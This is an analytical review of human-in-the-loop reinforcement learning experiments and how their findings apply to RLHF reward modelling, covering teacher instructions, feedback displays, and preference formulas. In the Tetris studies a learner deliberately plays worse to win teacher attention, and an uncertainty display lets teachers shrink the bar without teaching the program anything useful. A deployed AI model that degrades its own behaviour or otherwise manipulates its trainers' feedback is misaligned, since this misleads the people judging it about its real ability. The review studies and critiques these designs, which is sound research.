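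*Grounding Insight* proposes a signal that would let the teacher see this hidden progress. At each step, the program averages the size of its last five prediction errors, regardless of whether the results were better or worse than predicted. In simulation, the signal peaked when the robot discovered a reward, and the peak moved to earlier steps as the robot's values improved. No teacher used the signal in this study, and inconsistent human feedback would probably make it misleading. If a teacher alternately praised and scolded the same action, the learner's predictions would keep being wrong, so the signal would stay high even though the learner was learning nothing.

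### Giving the teacher instructions

Another remedy is to tell people how to teach their particular learner. Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) tested this in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners* with 280 participants recruited through Mechanical Turk. They taught by choosing labelled examples, not by giving rewards.

In the first domain, cartoon faces, the learner had to recognise a category such as "angry". Each face had up to 16 features with two possible values each, and only the brows and the mouth determined whether it was angry. The best lesson for this learner has four examples. The teacher first shows an angry face, then a second angry face with all 14 irrelevant features changed, which proves at once that none of them matters. The teacher then shows two faces that are not angry, each with only one of the relevant features changed.

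The researchers promised extra pay for the best-trained robot, but of the 80 people who got no instructions, only one taught in this optimal way, and 17 eventually gave enough examples to identify the category. Many changed one feature at a time. That would help a human pupil, who might not notice 14 changes at once, but this learner detects them all. Another 80 people got step-by-step instructions based on the optimal algorithm. When given as many examples as an optimal lesson needs, their learners classified 82% of faces correctly, compared with 39% for learners whose teachers had no instructions.

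Seventeen of the 80 followed the instructions perfectly. Although 57 said they had no problems, many of them had made mistakes without noticing. The hardest part was remembering which feature they had just changed and putting it back. Another 40 participants got only a rule of thumb, which was to vary the angry faces as much as possible and choose other faces that were almost angry. They taught better than people without instructions, but not as well as those with the full procedure.

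The other two domains had no known efficient procedure for optimal teaching, so Cakmak and Thomaz tested only the rule of thumb, with 20 people in each group. In the first, participants chose photographs to teach the learner to tell polar bears from other animals. Those with instructions picked more confusing cases, such as a wolf in the snow, and their learners were ahead after five examples (p = 0.046), but by the end both groups' learners were almost perfect. In the second, participants drew Greek letters with a mouse to teach the learner to recognise alpha. Those with instructions finished in less time and with significantly more accurate learners.

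The large gain therefore comes from the domain with a complete recipe. It is also unclear how much of that gain would carry over to teaching by reward and punishment, where the teacher has to respond to whatever the learner does. In a separate study, Cakmak and Thomaz report similar effects with a learner that infers a goal from demonstrations, a task that at least involves a sequence of decisions.

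### Should the teacher adapt, or the learner?

Instructions take little effort to provide because they depend on the learner and the type of task, so they can be reused across lessons. The instructions for teaching "angry" work equally well for any other face defined by a list of features. Instructions also let engineers use the most capable learner. But someone has to work them out first, and they have to be simple enough for people to follow. Cakmak and Thomaz found that people came closer to the optimum with 8 features than with 16. They believe that explaining how the learner works could also improve people's teaching, but that it would take much time and effort. People would still have to work out the best lesson themselves, which is difficult even for specialists.

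Chuang and colleagues prefer to adapt the learner. They argue that when people and machines work well together, it is often because the people have learned how to handle the machine, which puts less experienced people at a disadvantage. Their evidence favours a short-sighted, fast-changing Q-learner. However, this learner would suit error-prone teachers poorly, because with a learning rate of 0.9, one wrong response can overturn a long run of correct ones. A short-sighted learner may also copy the teacher's judgements without learning the goal behind them, as Knox and Stone's blocked maze experiment showed.

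The teacher and learner can also share the work. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that the teacher provide the first two faces, which people found easy, and that the learner then ask about one feature at a time, so that nobody has to keep track. *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) describes a learner that estimates what the teacher thinks it believes and sends a message when this estimate differs from its actual beliefs. This made hardly any difference with an optimal simulated teacher, but it mattered when the simulated teacher was biased and lessons became longer, since the learner could then address what the teacher most likely meant.

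The four-tile task would be a good place to compare these remedies because its best strategy is known and easy to state. The teacher uses the smallest rewards that will get the dog to the far end, then teaches it to go right. Researchers could give this advice to half the teachers at each of two discount factors, 0 and 0.9. If advised teachers did equally well with both dogs, instructions would be enough, and the learner would not need to be made short-sighted. If they still did worse with the far-sighted dog, it would be harder to teach even for people who knew what to do, and the case for changing the learner would be much stronger.

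## What makes people give more feedback, or better feedback?

Besides giving teachers instructions, researchers have tried to improve feedback by changing what people believe about their role, how the learner behaves or what it displays. TAMER, the program that learns to predict a teacher's ratings, gets another training example each time the teacher responds, so frequent feedback should help it. But Knox and colleagues point out that feedback can improve in accuracy as well as frequency. In several experiments, people gave more feedback but the learner did no better.

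### Teachers and critics

In the first Tetris experiment by Knox and colleagues, students rated each placement by pressing one key for reward or another for punishment, and could press repeatedly for a stronger rating. The 27 students in one group knew that the program was learning from them. The other 30 thought they were critiquing a recording, although the program was learning from them too.

The researchers mainly expected that people who knew they were teaching would give much less feedback once the program played reasonably well. The critics would then end up with better programs, and designers would have a reason to deceive teachers about their role. But the researchers also had a conflicting expectation, that people would be more attentive if they knew they were teaching.

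The results supported neither. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they responded (p > 0.60) or in how many lines their programs later cleared (p > 0.33).

With groups of this size, a simple comparison of averages has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is a large effect. The chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation is slightly below 50%, so a non-significant result is only weak evidence against a moderate effect.

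To measure the evidence for no difference, Knox and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no difference" with how well they fit a range of possible differences. The Bayes factors were 4.67 for frequency and 4.28 for performance, so the data were more than four times as probable under no difference as under that range. But these figures depend on the range, and the standard one, which the researchers used, gives half the weight to differences larger than one standard deviation. With a range half as wide, even two groups with identical averages would give a Bayes factor of only about 2.8, just short of the 3 that researchers commonly treat as substantial evidence. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one remains possible.

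The instructions may also have hidden an effect of the belief about teaching. They told students to press a key if the program had made a good or bad move, which covers most moves, and both groups responded often. In the next experiment, the instructions were to respond if it felt necessary, and a group teaching the same kind of program responded less. The two experiments had different participants, but the small change in wording seems to have affected the amount of feedback more than the belief did.

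### A program that plays worse when the teacher goes quiet

The second experiment tested whether bad behaviour attracts attention. For each piece, the reactive program ranked the possible placements by predicted rating and picked out five: the best, the second-best, the one a quarter of the way down the list, the middle one and the worst. It then chose one of these at random, with bad placements more likely when the teacher had recently given less feedback. After an unbroken run of feedback, two turns without any would lower the program's measure of recent feedback frequency from 1 to 0.04, and a single response would raise it to 0.81, so the teacher could restore good play almost at once by pressing either key.

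Thirty people taught this program. Another 30 taught yoked programs, whose misbehavior followed a matched teacher's record, and 19 taught a program that always chose the placement with the highest predicted rating. Knox and colleagues again judged the teaching by how well frozen copies of each program played alone. These copies always chose the placement they rated highest, so deliberate bad moves could not lower their scores directly, and any difference had to come from what the programs had learned.

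Feedback frequency did not differ significantly between the groups across all 79 participants, although Knox and colleagues had expected the reactive programs to get the most feedback and learn the most. The programs that had always played their best moves cleared significantly more lines than the reactive programs (p = 0.015) and the yoked ones (p = 0.024).

Feedback rose only in a narrower analysis. The researchers reasoned that a program can't visibly misbehave until it has learned to play, so they kept only the teachers whose programs consistently cleared more than ten lines per game, and left out the first 160 moves. Few programs were close to that threshold; at the ninth test, 23 of the 79 cleared at most one line per game and 47 cleared more than 100. The selection kept 16 of the 19 teachers whose programs always played their best, but only 10 of the 30 in each of the other groups,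 partly because excluding a teacher who missed the threshold also excluded a matched partner. Among those who remained, teachers of reactive programs gave the most feedback, but the difference from the group with the best-playing programs was still not significant at the usual level (p < 0.1).

Selecting successful teachers could produce this difference even if nobody changed their behaviour. A reactive program plays its best moves only if its teacher responds often, and programs that played their best moves learned more. So the successful reactive programs may be the ones whose teachers would have responded often anyway. The selection would favour such teachers less in the group whose programs always played their best, because those programs did not play worse when their teachers were silent. Knox and colleagues describe their result as the first causal connection between misbehaviour and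 teacher attention, but the comparison between the full randomly assigned groups does not show one.

Knox and colleagues suggest two reasons why the misbehaving programs learned less. First, bad moves may have been less useful examples. A program that has to choose the best move gains little from knowing which of two poor moves is worse, and because TAMER's model of the ratings was simple, fitting the ratings of poor moves could make it less accurate about good ones. Second, the teachers may have become frustrated and given worse ratings. To separate these explanations, Knox and colleagues propose retraining the programs on the same moves, with the human ratings replaced by ratings from one fixed rule. If the misbehaving programs still learned less, the difference would be due to the moves they chose.

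### Graphs of uncertainty and performance

Researchers have also tried to increase trainers' engagement without making the learner play badly. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (2013), Li, Hung and colleagues added a bar graph above the Tetris board. One group saw how uncertain the program was about each placement, another saw how many lines it had cleared in each game so far, and a control group saw no graph. The researchers recruited 70 people in more than ten countries, encouraged them to train the program as often as they liked over seven days, and analysed the results of 51.

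| Graph | Teachers | Moves trained, compared with control | Key presses, compared with control | Final lines cleared per game |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (control) | 16 | | | 927 |
| Uncertainty | 19 | +274% | +390% | 645 |
| Past performance | 16 | +565% | +165% | 1,242 |

Both graphs led to more feedback (p = 0.016 for uncertainty and 0.034 for performance), but these tests were one-sided, and two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values. The differences in lines cleared were not significant (p = 0.24 and 0.27). In a longer analysis of the same experiment, *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (2015), Li, Whiteson and colleagues conclude that the performance graph improved learning and the uncertainty graph harmed it. The averages differ in those directions, but the experiment was too small to establish either effect.

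The two graphs also increased feedback in different ways. People with the uncertainty graph pressed keys about 30% more often per move than the control group, while people with the performance graph pressed them about 60% less often. The performance graph seems to have increased total feedback by keeping people playing longer. These figures come from dividing the increase in key presses by the increase in moves. Because they are ratios of averages, a few very persistent teachers may have influenced them heavily.

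Much of the extra feedback also came too late to help. The programs made almost all their improvement in the first 600 moves, but some people continued for thousands more. People with the uncertainty graph were still giving a lot of feedback long after their programs stopped improving.

### Lowering the bar without improving the program

A weakness in the uncertainty graph could explain why more feedback didn't help. The graph showed low uncertainty whenever the program had received feedback in similar positions, whatever that feedback was. The program calculated uncertainty by adding the distances from the current position to the three most similar positions with feedback, weighted 0.55, 0.3 and 0.15.

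Suppose the three distances are 10, 20 and 40. The uncertainty is 5.5 + 6 + 6 = 17.5. If the teacher presses a key, the current position becomes a position with feedback, so the three distances become 0, 10 and 20, and the uncertainty drops to 0 + 3 + 3 = 6. The drop is the same whether the teacher pressed the right key or the wrong one.

Li and colleagues suspected that some teachers had begun to press keys just to shrink the bar. To test this in simulation, they took the control group's feedback and added random rewards and punishments to some of the moves that had received none. With random feedback on 25% of those moves, the retrained programs matched the uncertainty group's average uncertainty and final performance. After the first 400 moves, however, a rate of 50% matched the uncertainty levels better, which suggests that teachers became more careless once their programs had stopped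 improving.

The simulation shows that careless feedback would be enough to explain the result, but it doesn't show that people were careless. Teachers with the uncertainty graph also responded to a wider range of board positions, including stacks that were high in the middle. Careful ratings of unhelpful positions might do similar harm. Comparing the teachers' ratings with a strong Tetris program's ratings of the same moves would show whether accuracy fell.

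Among people who saw the uncertainty graph, those who scored higher for empathy on a questionnaire trained worse programs (r = −0.73, p = 0.004). Perhaps they were keener to reduce the program's apparent uncertainty. But the researchers calculated 24 such correlations, so this one needs replication.

### Competing with other teachers

If people work to improve whatever number they see, showing them a number that reflects the real goal should help. *Social interaction for efficient agent learning from human reward*, a study with 85 participants, added a leaderboard that compared each teacher's program with those of other teachers. It reports that the leaderboard substantially increased engagement and improved the programs' performance, and that messages about their program's rank led more teachers to train for longer.

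A much larger study found smaller effects. In *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* (Li, Hung and Whiteson, 2015), 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, 352 of them children, trained TAMER to play a version of Super Mario. Every visitor saw TAMER's past performance, and some also saw the scores of family members or friends who were training in the same room. Seeing these scores increased feedback slightly (p = 0.05, r = 0.10), but the improvement in play was not significant (p = 0.30, r = 0.04).

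A correlation of 0.10 means that the leaderboard accounted for about 1% of the variation in feedback. The museum study doesn't test the performance graph, since everyone had one. The setting may have limited the effect, because museum visitors probably had less opportunity to keep training than people who had a week at home.

### Showing what comes next

A display can also help people decide when feedback is unnecessary. Thomaz and Breazeal had the robot in Sophie's Kitchen use its gaze to show which actions it was considering. According to a summary on the website CogSci Summaries, people then gave less guidance when the robot was certain what to do and more when it was uncertain. Li and colleagues note that the gaze reduced redundant guidance but did not improve learning any further. Reducing redundant guidance still saves the teacher effort, so the amount of feedback is a poor measure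 of success on its own.

The same summary describes a version of the game in which players could direct a reward at the robot itself. This option evened out the number of positive and negative rewards, which supports Thomaz's idea that some of the surplus praise was encouragement. Giving people a separate way to encourage the robot may therefore make their other feedback more informative.

### Slowing down when unsure

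Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *A Need for Speed*, used the learner's speed as a signal. Their virtual dog had to carry out commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room", and took between 0.5 and 2 seconds per step depending on how sure it was of its next action. The program measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one action is certain to be right and rises as the probability is spread more evenly:

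H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the probability that a given action is the best one. The time per step was then

T = 0.5 + 1.5 / (1 + e^(−10(H − 0.5)))

A dog takes 0.51 seconds when it is certain of its next action, 0.72 seconds when it gives one action a 90% chance of being right and another 10%, and 1.81 seconds when it gives two actions equal chances.

Sixty Mechanical Turk workers each trained two dogs. The adaptive dog, which varied its speed, learned in significantly less time than a dog that always moved slowly and needed a similar number of actions. It needed fewer actions than a dog that always moved fast and took about as long. Training accuracy did not differ significantly. The adaptive dog got about as much total feedback as the fast one, but over fewer actions, and people were more likely to give feedback when it moved slowly.

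Peng and colleagues conclude that changing the dog's speed directs feedback to the places where the dog needs it. But a slow step also gives people more time to press a key, and the researchers say they have no evidence on whether people took slowness as a sign of doubt. An experiment could test whether the extra time alone explains the effect by using a dog that slows down at moments taken from another person's lesson. If people responded just as often to its slow steps, the extra time would be enough of an explanation.

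Telling people that the dog's speed reflected its confidence significantly increased how much feedback they gave (p < 0.05), but accuracy, time and number of actions stayed about the same. Of the people with a preference, 73% preferred a dog that moved at a constant speed, mainly because they found it easier to predict or control.

An earlier experiment with 30 workers suggests that the task itself can matter more than any of these signals. In *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, Peng, Loftin and colleagues used the same house and found that in about four-fifths of training runs, people responded to at most half of the correct actions and at most half of the wrong ones. This was true of only about 2% of Mechanical Turk sessions in the task where a dog chased rats. The dog in the house often acted correctly without any feedback, so people had less reason to respond.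 People also did 37% less training when the dog moved slowly, possibly because they got tired of waiting.

### The cost of influencing the teacher

A learner that plays badly to get attention makes its own ability harder to judge. If people rate a move partly by comparing it with the learner's usual behaviour, as the virtual-dog experiments suggest, deliberate mistakes could lead them to praise mediocre moves. The learner would then get more feedback, but it would be less accurate. Knox and colleagues also suggest that the teacher may experience the bad moves as punishment for not paying attention. They warn that a learner that can get attention this way should not always do so, because giving feedback takes effort, and propose that it ask for attention only when it lacks confidence.

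The uncertainty graph partly followed that advice, and it accurately showed what it measured. It could still mislead teachers because they could reduce the uncertainty it showed without teaching the program anything useful. A good display therefore has to show a measure that bad feedback can't easily improve.

Hilpert and colleagues proposed a signal in 2026 that tracks the learner's recent prediction errors. It avoids this weakness because random feedback keeps it high. But if a teacher praised every action, the feedback would be easy to predict, and the signal could fall even though the learner had no way to tell good actions from bad ones.

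The learner in *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) sends a message when the teacher seems to have misunderstood it, which gives the teacher a specific mistake to correct instead of a number to reduce. Both proposals have so far been tested only with simulated teachers, which do not get bored, feel sorry for the learner or try to make a bar shrink.

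## How much of this carries over to training AI systems from human preferences?

People who help to train a language model usually read two finished answers to the same request and choose the better one. They rarely teach the model live, so laboratory findings that depend on watching a learner act and improve may not apply. Findings that come from how people form and express judgements are more likely to carry over.

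### From comparisons to a reward function

In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to these choices so that preferred answers tend to score higher. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that score well. The language model is therefore a reward-maximising learner, but its reward is the reward model's prediction rather than praise from a person.

According to Metz and colleagues, users of commercial chat systems can often only press thumbs up or thumbs down, or choose between two answers. Developers also train on answers written by people, judgements by other AI models, and automatic checks for tasks such as mathematics and programming. The findings about teachers therefore matter most for qualities that no automatic check can measure.

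### The usual model of the judge

To fit a reward model, developers need a formula that relates rewards to choices. The usual one is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

where r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two outputs and β is a consistency parameter. With β = 0, the judge chooses at random. As β grows, the judge picks the better output more and more reliably. With β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula that Ji and Chen used for the GUIDE recordings.

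| Difference in reward | β = 0.3 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 51% | 52% | 57% |
| 1 | 57% | 73% | 95% |
| 3 | 71% | 95% | over 99.9% |

In policy shaping, a teacher with a consistency of 0.8 is wrong about one action in five, however obvious the right answer is. The formula for preferences between two outputs is more realistic in one respect, because it has the judge make more mistakes when the outputs are close in quality.

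Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities the same, so if every judgement has the same β, setting it to 1 only fixes the units of reward. The choice matters when judges differ in β. Suppose a judge with β = 1 compares two answers to a medical question, and a judge with β = 0.3 compares two answers to a legal question. In each pair, one answer is better by 1. If developers assume β = 1 for both judges, the reward model will learn a difference of 1 for the medical answers but only 0.3 for the legal ones, because the second judge's more frequent mistakes make the legal answers look closer in quality than they are.

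### Which laboratory findings could apply?

Most of the answers here are inferences from how the tasks differ, because few researchers have tested the same effect in both settings.

Reaction delay is no longer a problem, since the judge sees the whole output before responding. Part of the credit assignment problem remains, because a choice between two long answers doesn't show which sentence decided it. The reward model has to infer that from many comparisons.

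Judges who have to respond to every pair also can't give less feedback as the learner improves, though they can still get tired and choose carelessly. When feedback is optional, silence again becomes hard to interpret. Metz and colleagues point out that a voluntary thumbs up or down probably marks an unusually good or bad answer, and that silence may mean agreement. The experiments on types of teacher suggest that the meaning of silence also depends on the person.

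The surplus of praise should cancel out when a judge compares two answers, if the judge is equally generous to both. A rating of a single answer would still be inflated.

A similar argument applies to policy-dependent feedback. A judge may expect more of a language model as it improves, but when the judge compares two answers from the same model side by side, the higher standard applies to both. If the judge rates answers individually, an answer that got four stars early in training might get three later, so ratings from different stages of training would not be comparable.

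Asking judges to compare answers can't remove differences in what they want, like those between teachers in the dog experiments. Even when both choose carefully, one judge may prefer the more accurate of two answers and another the friendlier one.

### What each kind of feedback assumes

Metz and colleagues classify feedback along nine dimensions, such as whether a person evaluates or instructs, considers one output or several, and responds on request or voluntarily. Their formal definitions make it easier to see what a developer must assume to turn each kind of feedback into reward.

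| Feedback | What the developer assumes |
|---|---|
| Rating of one output | The number has a stable meaning across outputs and over time |
| Choice between outputs | The judge applies the same standard to the outputs shown together |
| Demonstration | The behaviour is the best possible, or its quality is known |
| Optional thumbs up or down | The judge's reasons for responding don't distort the sample, or the developer can allow for them |
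| General rule | The rule also holds in situations the person hasn't seen |
| Facial expression | A separate program can translate the expression into a value |

Metz and colleagues list problems that other researchers have reported, including that people use the same scale differently and that their judgements depend on the available options. Asking people to compare answers instead of rating them reduces the first problem but can make the second worse. Comparisons also don't show how good either answer is, because a judge who dislikes both can only say which is less bad.

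### Does the consistency parameter matter?

Developers often leave β out of the formula, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether estimating β helps. In their simulations, the reward for moving through a grid depended on the colours of its squares. A simulated person first gave feedback according to four known reward functions, which the program used to estimate β. The program then had to infer an unknown reward function from 1,000 candidates, using five responses based on that function. The candidates had fixed units, so setting β to 1 was an assumption about the person, not just a choice of units.

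When the simulated person was very inconsistent, the program did much better with the estimated β than with β set to 1, and almost as well as with the true value.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a judge mistakenly chooses the worse of two outputs whose rewards differ by 1, and the program must decide between the true reward function and its opposite. If the program assumes β = 0.3, the mistake favours the wrong function by odds of only 1.35 to 1, compared with 2.7 to 1 for β = 1 and 20 to 1 for β = 3. If the program assumes too low a value, it mainly needs more judgements before it becomes confident. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a low value when unsure.

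In further simulations of people with systematic biases, estimating β improved learning from the demonstrations of those who were short-sighted or gave too much weight to the most intense moments. It didn't help with people who were too optimistic about what would happen. Because β is a single number, it can express how often someone is wrong but not the direction of their errors.

In a user study, seven people answered five comparisons and gave five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. The researchers made the controls slippery so that demonstrations would be hard to give. The program estimated β from the feedback on four of the reward functions and used it to learn the fifth. This improved learning from demonstrations, especially when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request. It made little difference for comparisons, because people answered those almost perfectly.

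The study supports using different values of β for tasks of different difficulty. We can infer little from it about how consistently people judge a language model's outputs, because its participants were applying rules they had been given to coloured squares. Estimating β this way also requires a reward function that both the person and the program know, and nobody has such a function for essay quality. Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to estimate β without one.

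### Ratings against comparisons

In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024), 20 people gave feedback on simulated robots. Each person spent 30 minutes rating clips of one to two seconds as good or bad and 30 minutes choosing between pairs of clips, with the two tasks in random order. They gave about 14 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute. Because each comparison covers two clips, they got through about 17 clips a minute when comparing and 14 when rating.

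Participants found comparisons more demanding than ratings, though they liked the two methods equally. On the two tasks with a standard score, robots trained from ratings did about as well as those trained from comparisons, or better. Only seven people taught each of these robots.

One of the researchers also tried scales with two to eight classes. The robot learned better with three to seven classes than with two or eight, but the result comes from one expert judge and three runs per scale. White and colleagues suggest that people struggle to give each class a clear meaning when there are too many. They also warn that tired people may rate inconsistently, but they did not measure this.

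The robots in this study were still learning while people judged them, so it falls somewhere between live teaching and offline judgement.

### Eight people rate recorded behaviour

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, had eight people rate a fixed set of recordings instead of a live learner. The participants rated one or both of two tasks, a robot arm reaching for a target and a hopping robot. They gave 100 ratings per task and chose how many rating classes to use.

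The raters used from 4 to 12 classes and filled them very unevenly, sometimes putting only one recording in a class. They often gave different ratings to recordings that had earned similar scores from the task's own reward function.

Judges can therefore differ from one another and in how they use the scale even without a live learner. The different ratings for recordings with similar scores are harder to interpret. Kharyal and colleagues see them as preferences that the task's reward function doesn't capture, such as a liking for smoother movement. But people may also have changed their standard, lost concentration or reacted to the recording they had just seen, since a mediocre attempt looks better after five terrible ones. The recordings were fixed, so participants' teaching could not have changed the robot, but their expectations could still have changed between recordings. The study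 had no live-teaching group, so it can't show whether people's standards shift less when they judge recordings than when they teach live.

Kharyal and colleagues designed their method to cope with uneven scales. It takes one recording from each class and adjusts the reward function until the predicted scores put the recordings in the same order as their classes. It can use ratings from a judge with 4 classes or one with 12, because it needs only the order of the classes, not the distance between them. With these ratings, robots learned faster and reached higher scores than with White and colleagues' method, which tries to fit the scores into a range for each class. The new method's mathematical guarantees assume that nobody ever puts a worse recording in a higher class.

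Tests with real judges are still fairly rare in this field. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of preference-based algorithms from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the algorithms on anyone but themselves.

### Do people judge the result or the decisions?

When an output is a series of actions, the formula for preferences needs a single value for the whole series. Most researchers add up the rewards of the individual steps. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose regret instead, meaning how far the actions fell short of the best available ones:

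regret = the sum of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) over all steps

V\* and Q\* are the values of a state and an action if the learner behaves as well as possible from then on. The probability of preferring A to B becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(regret(B) − regret(A))))

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. In clip A it takes two steps towards the goal, and in clip B it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so a model based on summed reward predicts that people will choose A 50% of the time. But A has a regret of 0 and B has a regret of 4, because B leaves the robot four steps farther from the goal than A does. The regret model predicts that people will choose A 98% of the time.

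Regret resembles the advantage function in COACH, but it compares an action with the best possible behaviour rather than with the learner's usual behaviour. If three actions have values of 2, 5 and 8, their regrets are 6, 3 and 0 no matter how the learner has behaved before. This fixed standard could explain why people punished the dog that kept taking the same detour, but not why they judged that detour differently after a bad dog's runs.

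To test the two models, the researchers recruited people through Mechanical Turk and taught them to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and most steps carried a small penalty. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After exclusions, the data contained 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

| Model | Prediction loss | Average probability given to people's answers |
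|---|---:|---:|
| Chance | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Lower loss means better predictions. The last column converts the loss to a probability, using a geometric average. The regret model does modestly better. Participants could call two clips equally good, and neither model can get a loss below 0.69 on such an answer, so the figures somewhat understate how well both models predict choices when participants preferred one clip.

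A second analysis compared only pairs with the same difference in summed reward. People still tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed (p < 0.0001), which is stronger evidence that summed reward doesn't fully explain their preferences. However, participants had learned the scoring rules and practised driving before judging the clips, which may have encouraged them to think about good decisions. People who don't know the best course of action can't judge regret accurately.

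### The loop problem without a generous teacher

Summed reward also has a mathematical weakness when people compare clips of equal length. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step raises both totals equally, so the predicted preferences don't change. Rewards of −1 and +1 per step therefore fit the data equally well, but a robot learns to reach the goal quickly with −1 and to stay away from it and keep collecting reward with +1.

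This is a positive reward cycle, and it can arise even if no judge has been too generous with praise. Comparisons cancel out a judge's excess praise, but they also remove the information about whether another step is worth taking. Knox and colleagues show that predicting preferences from regret avoids the problem, because adding a constant to the reward can change which actions are best, and so change the predicted preferences.

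*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but developers assume they judge by summed reward. The result is likely to depend on how far ahead the learner looks. The best action in each state has a regret of 0 and every other action has a higher regret, so a learner that considers only the next action can still choose correctly. A learner that adds up future rewards may get stuck in a loop if the fitted reward happens to include a positive constant, a problem TAMER avoids by not looking ahead.

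### Can instructions make people fit the model?

Developers could try to get people to judge as the formula assumes, instead of changing the formula to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery task in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They showed participants the summed reward or regret of each clip, taught them to calculate it, or changed the question they asked.

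| Change | People per group | Closer to summed reward? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Show the figure beside each clip | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach it in one game, then test in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Change the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Slightly, not significant |

Showing people the figure is only a proof of concept, because developers who could calculate it would already have the reward function they were trying to learn. Changing the question is much easier. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had better immediate outcomes moved people towards summed reward, and asking which one reflected better decision-making moved them slightly towards regret. Wording can also affect preferences in ways its designers don't expect. In a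 version of the game with random events, a question meant to encourage a third way of judging instead moved people significantly towards regret.

The tests compared individual judgements rather than each person's average. Most groups had only nine or ten people, so a few unusual participants could have a large influence, and the p-values probably overstate the certainty.

Closer agreement with a model also didn't always lead to better learning. People who had learned to calculate summed reward followed that model more closely than the control group, but the reward functions fitted to their preferences produced worse behaviour. The researchers attribute this to the limits of what summed reward can reveal. In the experiment with two games, untrained people's preferences already matched the regret model more closely than trained people's preferences matched the summed reward model. Both results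 favour changing the formula over training people to use summed reward.

When people compare single answers from a language model, it hardly matters whether developers model their preferences with regret or summed reward. Regret is the value of the best possible answer minus the value of the answer given. Two answers to the same request share the same best possible answer, so their regrets differ only by the difference between their own values, as with summed reward. The two preference models differ when people compare whole conversations or long series of actions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, developers had not yet widely used preferences over multi-turn interactions in training.

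### People who judge language models

The closest evidence from this setting is work by Treiman and colleagues from 2024 and 2025. As Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report it, people often change their answers when they believe the answers will shape a learning system, and sometimes override their own judgement to teach it a norm they consider desirable. But in the Tetris experiment, knowing that they were teaching made no clear difference to how often students gave feedback. The task may explain the difference, because a Tetris player has little reason to reward a bad move on principle, while someone judging an answer about fairness might choose the one they think a machine ought to give.

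A judge might use feedback to send the learner a message, as Ho and colleagues' dog trainers seemed to do. The preference formula, however, treats the judge's choice as a report of what the judge likes. If the lesson the judge meant to teach differs from what the judge likes, the reward model will learn the lesson, and developers may mistake it for the judge's own taste.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Buyl and colleagues, which found that judges have considerable freedom in interpreting principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and that judges differ in how they use that freedom. This is the best sign that differences between teachers carry over to language models, but the study is about how people interpret their instructions and doesn't show whether they become stricter as a model improves.

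Disagreement of this kind is easy to confuse with inconsistency. Suppose 60% of judges always prefer a cautious answer and 40% always prefer a direct one. With β = 1, the formula gives a reward difference of about 0.4, the same as if every judge had been unsure and chosen the cautious answer 60% of the time. Asking the same people about the same pair again would distinguish the two cases, because judges with fixed preferences would repeat their answers, while unsure judges would often change theirs.
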